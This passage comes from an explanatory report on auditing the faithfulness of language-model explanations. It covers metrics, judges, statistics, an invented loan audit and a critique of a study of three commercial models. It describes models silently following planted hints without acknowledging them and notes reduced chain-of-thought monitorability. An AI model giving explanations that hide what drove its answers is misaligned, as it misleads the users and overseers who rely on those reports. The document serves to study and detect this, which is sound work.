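Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target for training. The counts support this only slightly, since 85% is hardly more than 83%. The 55 cases also exclude five in which they trained Llama to imitate the best chains for LogiQA. If none of those five had improved, the 85% would fall to 78%.

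The sizes of the gains support the conclusion better. Training on unlearning improved early answering and filler tokens in all 11 cases counted for each, and the gains were over 80% as large as those from training on each metric directly. Gains in unlearning from training on the other metrics varied more. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens improved unlearning about 79% as much as direct training did, while training on early answering improved it about 23% as much. All these gains were small. The largest average improvement in unlearning from a chain edit was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

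Metrics can also improve together without the explanations becoming more faithful. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 after reading its chain and 0.60 after reading dots instead, for a filler-token score of 0.20. If training raises only the first probability, to 0.95, the filler-token score rises to 0.35, and the early-answering score will probably rise too. The actual training changed more than the explanations, since accuracy on OpenBookQA improved in every configuration.

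In one example, Qwen2.5 7B had to choose a good way to improve one's health. Before training, it picked a spa trip but wrote that the benefits might have little to do with general health. After training, it picked the same option and wrote that rest promotes health, so a spa trip fitted best. Only the second chain supports the answer. The model may have become more faithful, or it may only have become better at justifying an answer it would have given anyway. Sun and colleagues claim only to have measured how far the metrics agree, not to have verified that any of them is valid.

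### What a single score can support

Even a metric with perfect diagnosticity wouldn't tell an auditor how to read one score. Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer, and scores may differ more between questions than between explanations:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Question 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This metric ranks both pairs correctly, so its diagnosticity is 1. But any pass mark low enough to accept both faithful explanations would also accept the unfaithful one that scored 0.50. If the lender's model gives the explanation "income is too low" and it scores 0.50, the auditor can't tell whether the explanation is faithful.

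She can still report what happened in the test. If replacing the chain with dots lowers the probability of rejection from 0.90 to 0.40, the decision depended on that text being present. This result covers one edit to one chain, and it would be wrong to call the explanation 50% faithful. It also doesn't show whether the postcode led the model to write the chain.

Using a score to compare two models also assumes that the metric works equally well on both. In the table of diagnosticity scores, early answering ranked 57% of Qwen's counting pairs correctly and 72% of Gemma's, so a difference between the two models' early-answering scores might come from the metric. Jia and colleagues found this kind of failure when validating their information-flow measures, one of which ranked two models in the wrong order.

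## How to assess an explanation in practice

No single score can show that an explanation is faithful, so an auditor has to combine several tests. Three papers give advice on how to do this. Their advice overlaps a good deal, but differs on whether changing a language model's input is a sound way to test its explanations.

### Three sets of guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg give five rules for evaluating faithfulness:

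1. Say whether you are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and choose a method that suits it.
2. Don't ask people to judge the quality of the explanations.
3. Don't use correct answers supplied by people as the standard.
4. Don't take it on trust that an "inherently interpretable" model explains itself faithfully.
5. Don't treat people's performance with the explanations as evidence.

Developers call a model "inherently interpretable" when they claim to have designed it so that people can read how it works. Researchers thought of attention weights this way until tests cast doubt on them. People can easily make the same mistake with a chain of thought, because it comes before the answer and looks like a record of how the model reached it. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, a chain of thought has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

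Herrewijnen and colleagues wrote their guidelines specifically for self-explanations. To assess plausibility, evaluators should consider raters' expertise and accept more than one valid explanation. To assess faithfulness, they should allow for variation between runs and treat sensitivity to wording as a separate source of variation. They should also consider whether the model answered from stored knowledge and whether the edited text contained patterns it could exploit. For example, language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so a model might treat an application it edited differently from one a person edited.

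When researchers judge whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, Young recommends that they publish their method, including the full prompt for any language-model judge. Young also recommends that they run at least two judges on the same cases, report the range of results, and be cautious about comparing figures from papers that used different judges. A second judge needn't cost much. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to label 10,276 chains, or about half a cent each.

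### Whether to edit the input at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that perturbation tests don't suit self-explanations, because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified don't hold for language models. Young's recommendations rely on a perturbation test, since planting a hint changes the input. Jacovi and Goldberg take no position on whether such tests suit self-explanations.

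These objections are good reasons to add controls, such as reruns, rewordings and masking the whole input, but not to stop editing inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask evaluators to account for these problems, which assumes that some testing will continue, and they don't propose a replacement for input editing.

Some conclusions also hold without the three assumptions. If repeated runs show that the lender's model rejects an application far more often with one postcode than with another, the postcode almost certainly affected the decision, even if the model sometimes reasons differently about similar applications.

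Jacovi and Goldberg exclude people's ratings and performance from evaluations of faithfulness, while Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to collect both. These guidelines are compatible if evaluators use the ratings to measure plausibility and the performance to measure usefulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about correct answers suggests that an auditor running a hint test could point the hint at any option other than the model's first answer. Young's hints point to wrong options, so the researcher needs an answer key. The changed test would also work for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to grant a loan, and for questions the model gets wrong.

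### A procedure in six steps

1. State the claim. "Her income decided this rejection" predicts what should happen when the income changes, so a test can count against it. "The explanation is faithful" makes no definite prediction. The auditor should decide in advance which results would count against the claim.
2. Measure how much the answers vary by themselves. Run each prompt several times, then run versions that differ only in wording. If plain reruns change 8% of decisions, an edit that changes 9% has shown nothing.
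3. Choose at least two tests that rest on different assumptions. Early answering and filler tokens are a poor pair, because both remove text and count a changed answer as a good sign, so a model that is easily confused would pass both. Changing the income and giving the explanation to a predictor would be a better pair.
4. Add controls. Mask the whole application to check that the model uses it, and change a detail that shouldn't matter. In a prediction test, substitute another model's explanation of the same decision.
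5. Have two judges with different criteria label any text that needs interpreting, and check a sample by hand.
6. Report the results as ranges, separately for each task and each kind of influence. When Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 30 medical exam questions, its faithfulness score was 0.50, but the 90% credible interval ran from 0.18 to 0.77. The score alone would have suggested far more precision than 30 questions can give.

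### What access each check needs

Which tests an auditor can choose depends on what she can see and change:

| What the auditor needs | Checks she can run |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Repeating or rewording a prompt; editing or masking the input; having the model classify its own edited text |
| Answers and a written explanation | Prediction tests; checking whether the explanation mentions an inserted word or an edited concept |
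| A visible chain of thought | Checking whether the chain acknowledges a hint; giving the chain to another model |
| Token probabilities | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency; CC-SHAP |
| The ability to edit the chain | Early answering; adding mistakes; paraphrasing; filler tokens |
| The model's weights | Unlearning; blocking attention; gradients |

With an open-weight model, she can run all of them. OpenAI makes the raw chain of thought available for its open-weight gpt-oss models but not for the models it hosts, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

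Anthropic and OpenAI don't give developers the raw reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says they can request a summary, which a different model writes. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, also describes only an optional summary. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the auditor can't tell whether the reasoning model or the summariser left it out. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing reference to the hint might not count as one.

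Auditors can't edit these chains. Both companies can return the reasoning in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue, and Anthropic requires developers to send it back unchanged. But some models let developers turn reasoning off, so an auditor can still compare answers with and without it. Claude Opus 5 allows this at low, medium and high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 never does.

Token probabilities are also hard to get. OpenAI lists an option to return them for the visible answer, but in July 2025 Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed both token probabilities and the temperature setting as unsupported for reasoning models. An auditor who can't set the temperature to 0 has more reason to repeat her runs.

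An evaluator could ask the model to write its reasons in the reply. But a reasoning model may already have reached its answer in its hidden reasoning. The visible reasons would then be closer to a post-hoc explanation, even if they came before the stated answer. Anthropic also warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning.

Even someone who can read the raw chain of thought can't assume it will stay equally informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

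### An invented audit

The figures in this example are invented. The lender's auditor wants to know whether the model discloses pressure from a branch manager, and she can read its chain of thought. She writes 400 multiple-choice questions about loan applications, each with four possible decisions. She asks the model every question twice without a hint, and once with a note that the manager favours an option other than the model's first answer.

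With the note, 120 answers (30%) switch to the favoured option. On the plain rerun, 12 (3%) do. Chance therefore probably explains about 12 of the 120 switches, and the note explains about 108.

Two judges read the 120 chains. Judge A looks for any mention of the note. Judge B requires the chain to give the note as a reason for the answer.

| | B: acknowledged | B: not acknowledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
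| A: acknowledged | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A: not acknowledged | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 54 | 120 |

The acknowledgement rate is 90/120 = 75% for judge A and 66/120 = 55% for judge B. For a share p of n cases, the Wilson method, which Young also uses, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The intervals are 67% to 82% for judge A and 46% to 64% for judge B. They account for chance in which cases the audit included, but not for mistakes by the judges.

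The judges agree on 60 + 24 = 84 chains, so their agreement corrected for chance is

p_o = 84/120 = 0.70

p_e = 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525

κ = (0.70 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) ≈ 0.37

McNemar's test shows whether one judge is consistently more lenient. It uses only the chains on which they disagree:

χ² = (30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so judge A's leniency isn't due to chance. The criteria would lead us to expect this leniency. The six chains that only judge B accepted are more surprising, because a chain that gives the note as a reason must also refer to it. One of the judges probably made a mistake in each case, so the auditor should read these six first.

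She also has to allow for the 12 switches that happened by chance, although she can't tell which they were. If none of those 12 chains acknowledged the note, the two judges' rates among the other 108 are 90/108 = 83% and 66/108 = 61%. If all 12 did, the rates are 78/108 = 72% and 54/108 = 50%. Neither judge found an acknowledgement in 24 chains, so even if all 12 chance switches are among these, the note changed about 12 answers without either judge finding it acknowledged.

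Her report could say:

On these 400 questions, a note about the manager's preference switched 30% of answers to the favoured option, compared with 3% when the questions were rerun without the note. When an answer switched, the chain of thought mentioned the note in 75% of cases (95% interval 67% to 82%) and gave it as a reason in 55% (46% to 64%). The judges' agreement was limited (κ = 0.37). Some switches were due to chance, and allowing for them, the mention rate could be as high as 83% and the reason rate as low as 50%, before sampling error. The chain of thought often discloses this kind of pressure, but reviewers can't rely on it to do so.

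The figures don't allow her to call the model 75% faithful, or to say that it discloses its use of postcodes.

### An audit of three commercial models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. They ran three different tests and published their example prompts, search patterns and confidence intervals. However, they used only one judge and reported no repeated runs of the same prompt.

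In the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", and asked for an explanation of two to four sentences. These are the results when the hint was wrong:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with the hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that matched the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that acknowledged it | 0% | 51% | 0% |

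The effect on accuracy is far too large to be random variation. The acknowledgement rates are less certain, because they come from a program that searched for phrases containing "hint". It would miss an explanation with the words "the prompt gives B as the answer", and Afolabi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. They also examined only the short visible explanations. Young found that mentions of hints are far less common in final answers than in the reasoning before them, so any hidden reasoning may have acknowledged the hints more often.

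Claude's 51% acknowledgement rate probably measures how often its explanations mention the hint rather than how often its answers depend on it. Its explanations acknowledged the hint in 41 of the 80 cases where it gave the hinted answer (51%) and in 10 of the 20 where it didn't (50%). Because these rates are nearly equal, a reader couldn't use an acknowledgement to tell whether Claude had followed the hint. When the hint was right, Claude never acknowledged it, even though 11 of its answers changed.

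In another test, Afolabi and colleagues required the models to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which they interpret as evidence that the predictions often didn't depend on the steps. But the test edits the question rather than the chain of thought, and exam cases often repeat their clues. In the published example, they redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a baby's case history, but the next sentence still mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections.

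They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their own figures contradict this. Removals corrected 31% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones. Since it had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 correctly, that means about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 spoiled. The same calculation shows a net loss for the other two models. For Claude, it gives a fall in accuracy of about 8 points, which matches the paper's appendix but not the 1-point fall in its main text.

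The last of the three tests used solved examples whose correct answer was always B, similar to the biased examples that misled GPT-3.5 in 2023. This time the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but that isn't a failure, because the pattern had no visible influence to report.

Finally, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. Doctors gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy and Claude 3.65, while laypeople trusted the two almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.91. The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules their ratings can't be assessments of faithfulness, although the paper's abstract describes them that way. The ratings are still evidence that laypeople may not notice differences in quality that doctors can see.

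### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

Since faithfulness is so hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to evaluate actionability as well, meaning how far an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest three uses for explanations, each with its own kind of test:

| Use | What to test |
|---|---|
| Putting a technical explanation, such as word scores, into plain language | Whether non-experts interpret it correctly, spot possible errors and know when to overrule the model |
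| Giving a decision-maker arguments to weigh | Whether decisions become more accurate or faster than with no explanation or a simpler one |
| Having several models argue for different views | Whether a group considers more arguments and is slower to settle on one answer |

In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge the explanation as an argument, not as a report of how the model reached its conclusion. They haven't implemented or tested these proposals.

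The condition that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments, because an argument can be sound even if the model didn't use it. Whether the condition applies seems to depend on the action. A rejected loan applicant who wants to reapply, for example, needs a faithful explanation. If the lender tells her that her income is too low, she may take a second job and apply again, only for the model to reject her again because of her postcode.

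A credit officer who reads "After rent, she can't cover the repayments" can check the figures himself, and whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. But checking each fact won't reveal what the model left out, so he should also ask for the case for approving the loan. Arguments on both sides gave the most promising result in the study by Palod and colleagues.

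When a model puts a faithful technical explanation into plain language, it may leave out causes or invent them. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed output format and a separate verification step. For example, if the word scores give the postcode the most weight, a program can check that the letter to the applicant mentions it.
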